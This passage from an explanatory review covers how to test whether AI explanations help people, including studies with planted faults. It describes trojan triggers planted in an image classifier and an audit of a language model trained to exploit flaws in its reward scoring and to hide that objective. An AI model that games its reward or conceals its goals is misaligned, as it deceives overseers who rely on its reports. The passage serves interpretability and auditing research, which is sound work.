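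The interface can also keep explanations from helping. The fraud analysts thought explanations would save more time if the screen grouped the important details, so that they didn't have to scroll through the whole purchase. Rearranging a crowded page around six features might help even if adding a list of those features to the page didn't. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past.

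People may also need practice using explanations. In their normal work, the analysts get regular feedback on their mistakes, but in the experiment they got none and spent only a short time with each kind of explanation. Baer and colleagues, by contrast, gave their participants practice trials with feedback.

When an explanation doesn't help, researchers can narrow down the cause by adding a condition that ought to help if anything does. For the fraud analysts, this could be a short note from a senior colleague, which resembles the human baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. If the note made no difference either, the problem would more likely be the task or the interface. If the note helped and the list of features didn't, the problem would more likely be the explanation. None of the fraud or clinical studies described here included such a condition.

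Positive results, by contrast, may overstate how much explanations help. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also received more accurate advice, and the dermatologists who saw explanations had already seen the images. Testing professionals on real tasks makes the results more relevant to practice, but it doesn't prevent confounding.

### Planting a fault and asking people to find it

In most professional tasks, researchers know the right decision but not the model's real reason for its answer, so they can't check whether a participant has understood the model. They can check this if they train the model to rely on a reason they chose. Jabbour's team did this by training a model to predict pneumonia from age, but it scored clinicians on their diagnoses, not on whether they had identified this bias.

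Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked people about the fault more directly in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They built image classifiers with known defects, such as reliance on the background, and had participants use heatmaps to judge the models. Some heatmap methods did show the background a model relied on, but participants failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps and judged mainly by whether the predicted labels looked right.

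Adebayo and colleagues' follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested whether explanations help users find a fault they don't know about in advance, and found them ineffective. The task is easier for someone who already suspects, for example, that a model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, because they can check whether the heatmap highlights the tag. The explanations did especially badly with faults that have no visible location, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated a fault in models that didn't have it. Researchers can measure such false alarms only if they know which models don't have the fault.

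Planted faults can test explanations of what a network has learned as well as explanations of single decisions. In 2023, a team led by Stephen Casper planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Participants saw images that nine methods had synthesised from the network and tried to pick the trigger from a list. With any single method, they picked the right trigger less than half of the time on average, and three of the four versions of feature visualization did poorly. Participants did best when they saw the output of all nine methods together.

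This is a much harder test of feature visualization than choosing between two photographs from opposite ends of a ranking. It also suits methods that synthesise images, because a trigger may not appear in any dataset, so top-activating examples might never show it. But the participants chose from a list, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown trojan would have to describe the trigger without one.

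*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to an open search. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it could inspect the model's internals, including with sparse autoencoders, and could search its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

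The audit is good evidence that skilled people with these resources can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders help, because the successful teams had several advantages at once. To measure what the autoencoders contributed, researchers would need many teams with the same access to training data, half of them without autoencoders. The audit had only four teams, and such studies are expensive because each team is in effect a single participant.

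When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know the right answer, so they can score what participants found and not just how confident or convincing the participants were. They also don't need a proxy such as predicting the model's output. But these tests are less realistic. Researchers tend to plant faults that they can define in a sentence and reliably train into a model, while a real fault may be a mixture of weak tendencies that nobody intended. Participants also usually suspect that something is wrong, whereas someone checking a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find. Including models without faults, and not telling participants how many, would restore some of that uncertainty.

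### Interpretable features and useful ones

One practical use of sparse autoencoder features is steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to a language model's activations as it generates text. This should push the text towards whatever the feature represents. Anyone choosing an autoencoder for its interpretability would hope that the most interpretable ones also steer best.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, checked this with 90 autoencoders trained on three language models. For interpretability, they used an automated score like that of Paulo and colleagues, based on how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a written description. For steering, a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (*C*), followed the instructions (*I*) and read fluently (*F*).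 The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

steering score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

A text that is full of the right concept but ignores the instructions therefore scores 0.

The two scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30 (between 0.16 and 0.42). If you picked two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one would also steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 features active at once. It was slightly negative among those with 520 or more, although each of these groups contained only 15 autoencoders.

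Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They take this to suggest that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the features that steer best. This interpretation may be too strong, because the second analysis apparently compares interpretability with the gain from selecting features, and an autoencoder that already steered well had less to gain.

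A gap between the two scores makes sense because the interpretability score depends on what activates a feature, while the steering score depends on what the feature does to the output. A feature could activate on every text about cake and still have little influence on what the model writes next. A label based on what activates it would be accurate but a poor guide to its effects.

Both scores are automated, so neither tests human understanding. People who read the features' descriptions might choose better or worse features for steering than the language model's score implies. Researchers could test this by giving people descriptions of several features, asking which one would make the model behave in a certain way, and then amplifying the feature they chose.
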